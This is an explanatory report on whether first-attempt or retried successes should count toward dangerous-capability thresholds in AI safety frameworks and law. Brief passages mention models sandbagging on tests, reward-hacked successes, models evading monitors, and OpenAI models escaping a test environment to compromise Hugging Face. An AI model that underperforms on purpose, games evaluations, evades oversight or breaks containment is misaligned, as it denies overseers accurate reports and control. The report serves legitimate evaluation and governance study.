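# How first-attempt and repeated-attempt results should count toward dangerous-capability thresholds for AI models

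## What a retry is and why it can change a safety decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do something that would help to cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. AI developers run these tests on their most advanced models, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *FUSE* (2026), a framework for these tests, defines a dangerous capability as a model's ability to advance an adversary along a path to misuse. The definition excludes the harm that actually follows, because that also depends on the user's intent and any filters around the model. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, a skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible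 route to harm.

Several developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have published frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of dangerous capability at which the developer commits to further safeguards or restrictions. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, gives the example of a model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test whether a model has reached a threshold, experts first work out how an attack might unfold and where would-be attackers now get stuck. Evaluators then build tasks that represent those sticking points, run the model on them and count its successes. They compare the count with a reference point, such as an earlier model that the developer judged safe or the performance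 of human specialists, and someone then has to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the developer adds safeguards or, under some frameworks, does a second assessment of the remaining risk.

The count means little unless the evaluators tried hard to get the model's best work, an effort called elicitation. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques: prompts that push the model to break a task into parts, tools such as a command line, several copies of the model that criticise one another, and a scaffold (or harness), which is software that gives the model tools, memory, control loops and retries. It also lists generating several answers and choosing the best one, so extra attempts are themselves a form of elicitation. AISI cites research estimating that elicitation techniques improve performance about as much as using five to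 twenty times more computing power in training.

One test can therefore yield two results. The pre-retry result counts success on the first attempt only. The post-retry result also counts success on any later attempt or correction that the test allows. The usual terms in papers are pass@1, for success on a single attempt, and pass@k, for the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. However, pass@k normally refers to separate attempts, while a post-retry result may also include corrections the model made after someone told it that it was wrong.

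Evaluators also choose where a "first attempt" ends. AISI's *ReAct Agent* describes the standard set-up in Inspect, the program AISI maintains for running evaluations, in which the model calls tools and reads their output in a loop until it submits an answer. Before its first submission, the model may run its own code, read the error message and fix the bug twenty times, so a result from before any retry can already include a good deal of trial and error.

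### Four things called a retry

People who build AI agents use the word "retry" loosely. Pydantic's *Retries*, a manual page for one agent toolkit, distinguishes five meanings by software layer and warns that confusing them is the usual reason a run retries far more or far less than its programmer expected. For judging a capability, it is more useful to distinguish retries by what information the model has on the later try that it lacked on the earlier one.

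Sometimes a test breaks because a connection drops or the scoring code has a bug, and the evaluators run the item again. The model learns nothing from the broken run because it starts over with no memory of it. AISI's *Scoring Policy* for Inspect separates these breakdowns from wrong answers. If a model gets one item right and one wrong, a third item crashes during scoring and a fourth receives no readable grade, Inspect reports 50%, because it counts only the first two. Reruns can still skew a score. AISI's *Handling Errors* gives the example of a bug that only certain inputs trigger, so those items get more attempts than the others.

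A fresh independent attempt is similar for the model. The evaluators present the whole task again from the beginning, and the model again gains no information. Its output differs only because text generation is partly random. The difference is that the earlier attempt was a real one, so its failure counts.

The evaluators can also let the model continue after a failed submission. Inspect has a setting for this, which allows one attempt by default. If the scorer marks a submission wrong, the model carries on from where it was, knowing that its answer was wrong and keeping what it has found so far. The evaluators may include a hint in the message it receives. AISI argues that this often resembles real work, as when an engineer keeps fixing a bug while automatic tests report each failure. The argument holds where the real task has a comparable verifier, meaning something that determines whether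 an attempt has succeeded. A login page, for example, immediately shows whether a stolen password works, but a flawed laboratory protocol may give no sign of the flaw for weeks.

Finally, a verification prompt asks the model to check its work. AISI's *Solvers* describes a version in which Inspect sends the answer to the same model, or to another one, for criticism, and then asks for an improved answer. If the prompt is neutral, the model gets a second look at its answer and whatever the criticism contains, but no outside verdict. Inspect's default wording is neutral because it tells the model to repeat its answer if it was already right. If the prompt instead states that there is a mistake, the model learns the same thing it would from a failed submission, even if the evaluators think of the prompt as only a request to double-check.

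### A model that succeeds three times in ten

Suppose a developer's threshold applies to any model that "can carry out" a certain attack, and one key task stands in for that attack. A model solves the task in three of ten fresh attempts, and we assume that 30% is its true success rate. Two evaluators could both test this model correctly and get different results. One who runs the task once will see a failure 70% of the time, while one who allows ten attempts will see at least one success about 97% of the time, because the chance of ten failures in a row is only about 3% (0.7^10).

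The same ten runs can produce different scores, depending on the scoring method. AISI's *Scoring Metrics* describes several ways to combine repeated attempts in Inspect. For these runs, averaging gives 30%, requiring at least one success gives 100%, and requiring all ten attempts to succeed gives 0%.

A threshold worded as "can do X" does not specify whether a model must succeed on its first attempt or may succeed after several. The everyday meaning of "can" doesn't settle this, because it varies with the task. Most people would agree that a basketball player who sinks three in ten shots from the halfway line can make that shot, but not that a surgeon who succeeds equally often can perform the operation.

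Researchers also define "capability" in conflicting ways. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) uses "accuracy" for the chance of a correct answer in one attempt, and "capability" for whether a correct answer lies within the range of responses the model can generate. Its cut-off for capability is typically a success rate of between 0.1% and 1% per attempt, which the invented model easily exceeds. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if average performance stays significantly above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. By that definition, whether the invented model has the capability depends on the baseline chosen. There is a case for dropping the yes-or-no question, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) does by distinguishing whether a capability is absent, partially present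 or robustly present.

It is fairly common for a model to solve a task on some attempts and fail it on others. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gave Qwen3.5 122B-A10B, one of the weaker models in its comparison, four attempts at each of ten tasks. The model solved seven of them at least once and none of them every time, so it scores 70% if one success is enough and 0% if every attempt must succeed.

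Outside standards do not yet fill the gap. The US standards agency NIST sought comments until March 2026 on a draft guide to automated testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), a guide from an international network of AI evaluation bodies, builds on NIST's draft guide and adds advice on elicitation for outside evaluators.

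### Success and failure as evidence

Retries matter because one valid success shows that a model has an ability, even if earlier attempts failed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but a failure cannot set an upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out the model's best performance. Its example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of a set of software flaws on a test called CyberSecEval 2. When a project called Naptime gave the same model a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Most of the gain came from the scaffold and the rest from retries, so treating the original 5% as a ceiling would have been badly wrong even without retries.

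A more recent case matches the invented one. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, on a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Despite the seven incomplete runs, AISI concluded that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks on its own once it has access. The model never completed a second simulation, built around industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections. In later tests, AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed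 this second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. This does not prove that the earlier version could have done it, but the earlier failure soon stopped being a reason for reassurance about Mythos Preview in general.

The reasoning behind the asymmetry also applies outside AI safety. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper about whether language models have minds, argues that a failed task counts against a general ability only if the failure has no equally good explanation that is consistent with the model having that ability. Its example is the word "strawberry", which a language model may receive as three chunks of text instead of ten letters. A model that gets the spelling wrong may have a problem closer to perception than to reasoning. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) mentions unstable generation, ambiguous wording and errors in extracting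 the answer as other explanations for failure. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) adds refusals, tasks that are impossible because a file is missing, and sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

Failures are some evidence that a model's success rate is low, and more failures are stronger evidence. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) uses the rule of thumb that if every attempt fails, the true success rate is probably no higher than three divided by the number of attempts. After 128 failures, that limit is a little over 2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After ten failures, the limit by exact calculation is still about 26%, not far below the invented model's success rate. Both limits apply only to the prompt, scaffold and budget (the tokens, time, money or attempts allowed) that the evaluators used.

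A success needs scrutiny too, because much of the argument depends on its being valid. On a question with four options, blind guessing produces at least one right answer in ten attempts about 94% of the time, so a success after that many tries is no evidence of ability. A model may also score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. OpenAI reports that the evaluation organisation METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours, then cut the figure to about 6 hours after human reviewers excluded reward-hacked successes. Even a genuine success establishes the ability only under the conditions of the test. The network that Mythos Preview took over, for example, had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

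Showing that a model can sometimes complete a task also doesn't show that it would be useful to an attacker. A success rate of 30% means a little over three attempts per success on average. If attempts cost a few dollars and leave no trace, that rate may serve an attacker nearly as well as 100%, which is why OpenAI recommends that reports consider both the success rate and the expected cost of each success. But if a failed attempt alerts the victim, the result before retries may be closer to what the attacker can achieve.

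### The cost of each mistake

Suppose the invented model's developer tests it once, sees it fail and concludes that it is below the threshold. The developer releases the model without the extra safeguards, and anyone who tries ten times can get the capability that the test missed. Barnett and Thiergart observe that security measures must at least guard against the capabilities that evaluators have demonstrated. A developer can easily leave a capability unguarded if nobody has demonstrated it. The stakes are considerable in cybersecurity, where CSIS recounts that OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. That was a containment failure unrelated to how anyone counted attempts, but it illustrates the harm that safeguards are meant to prevent.

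If the developer counts any success after any number of retries, a model may cross the threshold because of an ability that no realistic attacker could use. People who need the model for legitimate work, including cybersecurity defenders, would then lose access. CSIS argues against over-restricting cyber-capable AI for this reason, and points out that automated systems in a US government competition found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. After the July attack, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

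The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may prefer to send too many models for further assessment, because missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running additional tests. This seems right for testing, where caution takes staff time and causes delay, but it is less clear that the same preference should govern the threshold decision, where caution means restricting a model. A rule of counting every retry when in doubt would need support from a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and with what access, skill, time and money.

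## How developers' frameworks and laws define having a capability

A developer writing a capability threshold has to describe an outcome, and usually also describes the person who would achieve it with the model's help. The developer could also state how often the model must succeed, in how many attempts and at what cost. OpenAI's published thresholds don't specify a number of attempts or a success rate. Whether a success on the seventh try counts therefore depends on less direct wording, mainly what the developer promises about elicitation and how much proof it requires before treating a threshold as crossed.

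### What OpenAI's thresholds ask for

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 because the document, most of which goes back to December 2023, no longer fits the systems the company is building. No new version seems to have appeared by 18 November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described other changes to its safety process, including safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence about a system's risk. OpenAI was still working on a framework for safety cases when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September.

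OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical capability creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold, and during development if a model reaches the Critical threshold.

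In biology and chemistry, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and compares the model's assistance with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Because the threshold depends on the novice's success, a model that produces a correct protocol three times in ten might help someone who can tell a good protocol from a bad one, but do little for someone who can't. OpenAI gives no measure of "meaningful" that would settle how to score such a model.

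The High threshold for cybersecurity doesn't specify an attacker. A model reaches it by removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Scaling concerns the number of attacks, so the hypothetical model from the previous section, which succeeds three times in ten, could plausibly qualify if failed attempts use few resources and don't get the attacker caught.

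A model with tools reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" or devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Because the first condition requires "many" systems, a lucky success against one would not meet it, but the condition does not specify how many tries the model gets at each system.

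The phrase "without human intervention" bears more directly on retries. OpenAI doesn't spell out how it applies, but the natural reading seems to be that a person has not intervened if software automatically reruns the model after a failed exploit, but has if a tester reads the failed exploit and tells the model where the mistake is. It would be hard to count a success after that kind of help toward this threshold.

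Only the self-improvement thresholds include anything like a performance figure. A model reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is achieving the improvement from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks. This measure avoids much of the problem with retries because failed experiments use up calendar time. A model that needs ten attempts at everything would show slower progress than one that needs two, unless it could run the attempts in parallel.

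OpenAI's framework considers cost earlier, when OpenAI decides which risks to track. One condition for tracking a risk is that nobody could already cause the harm with existing tools "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". A capability can therefore meet this condition by making an already possible attack cheaper. The thresholds themselves set no cost limit, so OpenAI could in principle count a success whether the computing cost ten dollars or a million dollars.

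### Approximating what an attacker could extract

OpenAI says its evaluations should approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract from the AI model. It commits to testing with the highest-capability settings, the best scaffolds available, and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. It also matches the test to the access it expects attackers to have. If it plans to release a model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone could then retrain, it should fine-tune the model as an attacker might.

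That list omits the number of attempts, but the principle applies to it too. If the adversary could try a task fifty times, a test that allows one attempt doesn't approximate what the adversary could extract. The principle can also limit retries. If a model generates fifty protocols and an expert biologist picks out the one that works, the test has measured something that a novice working without an expert couldn't do.

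This principle is in some tension with the promise to use the best scaffolds, because a novice may not know how to build one. OpenAI partly resolves the tension by aiming for "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". This allows for an attacker who is more skilled or better equipped than average, but still someone who might plausibly misuse the model. To turn this into a number of attempts, evaluators would need to know how much time and money the attacker has, and the thresholds don't specify either. OpenAI keeps more detailed threat models, which its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves.

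OpenAI also treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. Barnett and Thiergart similarly argue that failures can't establish an upper limit, but OpenAI's stated reason is that scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. OpenAI promises to watch for new techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed.

OpenAI's framework mentions an upper bound only for sandbagging, when a model may be underperforming on purpose. In that case, OpenAI can either find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored honestly. OpenAI says it also accounts for uncertainty in ordinary elicitation, but it doesn't specify a margin for it. It is therefore unclear whether a score just under the limit would lead to more testing or to a decision that the model is below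 the threshold.

### Where the numbers enter

OpenAI defines its capability thresholds mostly in words, but its automated tests use numerical "indicative thresholds". These are levels of performance, set in advance, that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. Any rule about attempts would have to apply to these indicative thresholds, because the same level can be easy or hard to reach depending on how many tries count.

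Suppose the indicative threshold is a 50% success rate on a set of hacking tasks, and a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt. The model's expected score is about 30%, well below the threshold, if evaluators count only first attempts, but about 66% (1 − 0.7^3), above the threshold, if they count a task as solved when any of three attempts succeeds. Outsiders would therefore learn very little from the 50% figure without knowing how many attempts are allowed.

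OpenAI compiles the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might include testing by human experts, laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators. It considers all the available evidence, including how sound the test methods were. The group sends its recommendations on safeguards to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision under the oversight of a board committee.

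If the automated tests stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. This is hard to reconcile with the lower-bound statement, because a low score might come from a test that allowed too few attempts. The group can still order a deep dive, and a careful group would presumably ask how many attempts the tests allowed, but the procedure does not require it to ask.

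OpenAI applies its framework again to an existing model if a significant change in deployment, such as adding major new features, means the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies. Deploying the model in a product that automatically checks its work and retries failures might qualify, since ordinary users would then get the retries that the original test left out.

### Has reached, could reach, or cannot rule out

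A framework also has to set a standard of proof, and OpenAI uses more than one. It tests new deployments that have a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks it hasn't addressed. It begins work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. Its firm requirements apply once a model has reached the High or Critical threshold, but it also calls for extra precautions with models it forecasts will reach Critical.

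OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, goes further. It describes cases in which OpenAI treated a model as having crossed a threshold, without direct evidence that it had, because the company couldn't rule it out. OpenAI offers this as an example of its caution and doesn't promise to do the same every time.

OpenAI used both standards in 2026 for Astra, a model then in development. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out a Critical cyber capability, and on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it said the model met the threshold. The 2025 framework had anticipated a different order of events, in which OpenAI would update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

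How much a few failed attempts should count depends on the developer's standard of proof. If a developer acts only when it has shown that a model reached a threshold, a single failed run gives it no reason to act. If it acts unless it can rule the threshold out, the same failure offers little reassurance, and it will usually need far more than a handful of attempts to justify not acting.

OpenAI explains in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that some of its evaluations can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't show that it has. This is compatible with Barnett and Thiergart's view that successes are informative and failures aren't, if the evaluation covers a skill that the dangerous task requires but that isn't enough on its own. For example, a model that can't exploit a known flaw when given instructions probably can't find and exploit unknown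 flaws by itself, but a model that can exploit the known flaw may still be far from doing so. Failing the evaluation supports this conclusion only if the model actually lacks the easier skill, so evaluators have to try hard to elicit it.

### How other developers word their thresholds

Other developers also describe thresholds mostly by the help a model gives to a certain kind of person. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies as of December 2025. It finds capability thresholds in nine and a commitment to full elicitation in seven: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati company G42. METR uses "full elicitation" to mean an intention to run evaluations in a way that doesn't underestimate what the model can do. Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with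 version 3.0, in February 2026, and Meta has since moved to a new Advanced AI Scaling Framework.

The thresholds in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy assume different actors, which affects how much a given success rate matters. CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) concerned significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. CBRN-4 concerned a substantial boost to the weapons programs of moderately resourced states, which have teams of experts. A state laboratory can test ten of a model's suggestions and discard nine, while a lone graduate may have the materials for only one try and no way to find out why it failed. A 30% success rate could therefore count for much more under CBRN-4, although a state program is also harder to boost substantially because it starts with more ability of its own.

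Google DeepMind bases its framework on Critical Capability Levels, which are the minimum capabilities a model needs to open a path to severe harm. In version 3.0, the first level for CBRN weapons applies when a model gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its severity, so the definition depends partly on success rates. If a model raises the chance that an attack works from 1% to 2%, and a successful attack would kill 10,000 people, the expected toll of each attempted attack rises by 100 deaths.

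Retries are part of the same calculation, which uses the chance that the attacker eventually succeeds, given as many attempts as they can make before running out of supplies or being discovered. That chance could be far above the model's first-attempt rate, or barely above it if one failure would alert the police. Google DeepMind's definition leaves evaluators to estimate these quantities for a set of reference scenarios.

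Meta's earlier framework came closer to requiring reliability. It based thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. In one scenario, small groups with low or moderate skill "can consistently execute" complex biological laboratory protocols. A group that completes a protocol once in ten tries probably wouldn't meet that description. But the scenario requires consistency from the group rather than the model, so a model that is often wrong could still make a group consistent if its members can spot the errors and ask again. Another scenario requires only that such groups acquire enough capability "to succeed" at complex workflows, which could describe a much less reliable group.

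Microsoft sorts capabilities into low, medium, high and critical risk. For CBRN weapons, a model is high-risk if it gives "meaningful uplift" to an expert developing a new threat, or to someone with a general science education developing a known one. One way it can become critical is by significantly lowering the barriers for a low-skilled person. Microsoft says it chose qualitative thresholds for their flexibility, because methods of assessing AI risk are still developing. This is reasonable, since a fixed success rate on today's tests could become meaningless once developers replace those tests, and a number chosen too early might keep a developer from responding to other evidence. But two evaluators can both follow the policy and reach different answers about the same model.

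Amazon is clearer than some other developers that the burden is on showing that a model has a capability, because it applies safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that the model has crossed a threshold. Microsoft's deeper assessments are meant to provide a "robust indication" of whether a model has a capability. Neither phrase specifies whether three successes in ten attempts would be enough.

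### What the law leaves to developers

Legislators have so far built on these frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two examples. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risks. A developer can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally.

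The EU Code requires signatories to define their own risk tiers in terms of what models can do. Signatories may also use estimates of risk or of a model's propensities, meaning its tendencies to behave in certain ways. As METR quotes the measure, the tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. A developer must therefore claim that its model falls short of some tier, and the strength of that claim depends on how many attempts the developer made to elicit the capability and how hard it tried.

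SB 53 gives developers similar freedom. Developers must describe in their frameworks how they define and assess the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. The thresholds may have several tiers, and this provision lets developers decide what each tier contains. A developer could satisfy it by publishing a rule that counts only first attempts, or one that counts any success in a hundred attempts.

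California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. The fines could discourage companies from making precise commitments. If a company promises fifty attempts per task and runs thirty, anyone with access to the test records can see that it broke its promise, whereas it is harder to show that a company broke a promise to elicit its models' full capability. Still, publishing a framework lets regulators and critics compare the company's later conduct with what it said it would do.

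OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both the company's SB 53 framework and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It covers smaller harms than the Preparedness Framework does, starting with risks of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI describes its cyber tiers as measurable, but defines them with phrases such as "substantial capability uplift" and "reasonably hardened targets", which evaluators would have to interpret before measuring anything.

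The legal document contains more about reliability. Its second cyber tier largely repeats the High threshold from the Preparedness Framework, but names small organizations as the beneficiaries. OpenAI's examples of what such a model can do include "consistency in operations to scale damage or avoid discovery". An attack that works three times in ten and exposes the attacker the other seven would fit this example poorly. However, "consistency" appears in an example and not in the definition, so it is unclear whether a model without it would stay below the tier.

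OpenAI uses similar language for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct a model or shut it down. A second-tier model can "reliably evade detection" across a variety of evaluation methods. The third tier instead describes the people monitoring the model, who can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control. A model could reach the third tier without evading its monitors every time, because occasional undetected evasion would make the monitoring unreliable. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and does not say what rate counts as "reliably".

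### How much the texts pin down

The frameworks are vague about much more than attempts. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would still score only 54%. On risk analysis and evaluation, the area that covers thresholds, such a company would score 39%, the lowest of the four areas assessed.

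They also found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions such as pausing development. The scoring standards are demanding and come from industries with decades of practice. The assessment measures only what companies wrote down, and a company might test its models far more thoroughly, or less thoroughly, than its framework promises.

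Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing a measurable sign of risk with a measurable standard for safeguards, which the developer must meet once the sign appears. For example, a rule about retries might require the developer to block 99% of attempts to misuse a model for a given attack if the model completes that attack in at least two of twenty tries, with a stated scaffold and budget. These numbers are invented for illustration. An outsider with the test results could check whether the developer had followed such a rule.

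The threshold wordings compare as follows. The Anthropic and Meta rows show policies that those companies have since replaced.

| Text | What the model does | Whom it helps | Wording on reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2, High (biological and chemical) | Gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known threats | Novices with a basic technical background | None |
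| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2, Critical (cyber) | Finds and exploits unknown flaws, or carries out new attack strategies | No one specified | "Many" systems, for the exploit-finding option |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, Tier 2 (cyber) | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks | Small organizations | "Consistency", in an example |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy v2.2, CBRN-3 | Significantly helps to create or obtain and deploy weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | None |
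| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework v3.0, CBRN level 1 | Gives help that adds expected harm at severe scale | Actors with low to medium resources | Implied by "expected harm" |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, laboratory scenario | Uniquely enables complex laboratory work | Small groups with low or moderate skill | "Consistently" |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework, High (CBRN) | Gives "meaningful uplift" | Experts, or people with a general science education | None |
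| EU Code of Practice, Measure 4.1 | Developer defines | Developer defines | Tiers must be "measurable" |
| California SB 53, threshold provision | Developer defines | Developer defines | None |

None of the wordings in the table specifies a number of attempts or a success rate. METR identifies xAI and the coding company Magic as relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the other developers, so their policies are more likely to set a fixed score. However, neither is among the seven companies that METR says have committed to full elicitation. A benchmark score gives a definite cut-off, but if a developer hasn't said how thoroughly it will elicit the model's capabilities or how many attempts it will allow, the same model could score above or below that cut-off.

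## How the chance of success grows with repeated attempts

A developer that wrote a number of attempts into its threshold would still need to know how much those attempts raise a model's score. For fresh attempts that don't affect one another, the calculation is short. Let p be the chance that the model succeeds on any single attempt. It fails with probability 1 − p, and it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

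pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.3, this gives 51% for two attempts, 83% for five and 97% for ten. Each attempt adds less than the one before, because it only matters if all the earlier ones failed. When p is very small, however, the chance of success grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has about a 9.5% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts, nearly a hundred times its first-attempt rate.

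The formula assumes that p is the same for every attempt. That is reasonable for fresh attempts, but not when the model tries again after learning that its answer was wrong, because the feedback may raise its chances or leave it stuck on a bad approach. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) excludes such retries from its calculations, along with methods in which a model reflects on its own work or repairs code after seeing it run. Evaluators have to run the test with feedback to measure its effect.

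### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs

Evaluators never know p exactly. They run a task n times, count c successes and estimate from those. The obvious method is to put c/n into the formula in place of p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's early coding model Codex, recommend a different estimate:

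pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Of the C(n, k) possible selections of k recorded runs, C(n − c, k) contain only failures, so the formula gives the chance that a random selection includes at least one success.

If a model succeeds in three of ten runs, we can estimate pass@5 from the 252 ways to choose five of those runs. Of these, 21 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The simple formula gives 1 − 0.7^5, or about 0.83.

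The two differ because Chen and colleagues' method uses each recorded run only once. After someone picks one failure, only six of the remaining nine runs are failures, then five of eight, and so on, so each further failure becomes less likely. The simple formula is equivalent to putting each run back before picking the next.

If the model's true rate were exactly 30%, 0.83 would be the right answer and 0.92 would be too high. But a model with that rate won't always succeed in exactly three of ten runs. With two successes the simple formula gives 0.67, and with four it gives 0.92, so one success too few lowers the estimate more than one too many raises it. Over many repetitions of the ten-run test, the simple formula would average about 0.76. Chen and colleagues' estimator is unbiased, meaning that it would average the true value, 0.83, though a single estimate can still be well off.

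The estimator also has limits that matter when ruling out a capability. It needs at least k runs to estimate pass@k, so ten runs can't provide an estimate of pass@50. If all ten runs fail, it returns zero for every k up to ten, even if an eleventh run could plausibly succeed. Chen and colleagues ran each problem 200 times to estimate pass@k for values of k up to 100. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) also warns against treating n as the number of test cases that a single submission faces. A program that passes nine out of ten tests counts as one failed attempt, not nine successes.

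Evaluators may also need different settings to measure first-attempt and repeated-attempt success. Language models have a "temperature", which controls how random their output is. For one mid-sized version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 worked best for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. An evaluator who chooses the best temperature for a single attempt and keeps it for repeated attempts will probably underestimate what the model can do with retries.

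### When some tasks are much harder than others

Developers often report a model's average success rate across the many tasks in a test suite. Putting that average into the formula can greatly overstate how many tasks the model will solve with repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a 40% chance per attempt on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average is 20%, so the formula gives a 67% success rate within five attempts. The model will actually solve about 92% of the first half and none of the second, which is 46% overall, and more attempts can't raise the total above 50%.

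Applying the formula for repeated attempts to a model's average success rate overstates how many tasks it will eventually solve whenever the tasks differ in difficulty. For instance, AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, averaged over five runs per task. If the model had a 73% chance on every task, it would solve about 93% of them within two attempts. If it solved the same 73% of the tasks every time and never solved the others, more attempts would add nothing. Telling these cases apart requires the success counts for each task.

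Real results fall far short of the simple prediction. Codex solved 28.8% of its 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred, but if it had had the same 28.8% chance on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them with a hundred. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern over a much wider range. An older model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, made 250 independent attempts at each of 300 real software issues. The share it solved at least once rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, exceeding the best single-attempt result of any system at the time, 43%. With the same 15.9% chance on every issue, it would have solved over 99% within thirty attempts.

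Brown and colleagues noticed that the share of solved problems often grew by a roughly constant amount each time they multiplied the number of attempts by a fixed factor. Going from 10 attempts to 100 might add about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. In the most extreme case, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, an increase of more than 300 times. The simple formula would have predicted about 86%.

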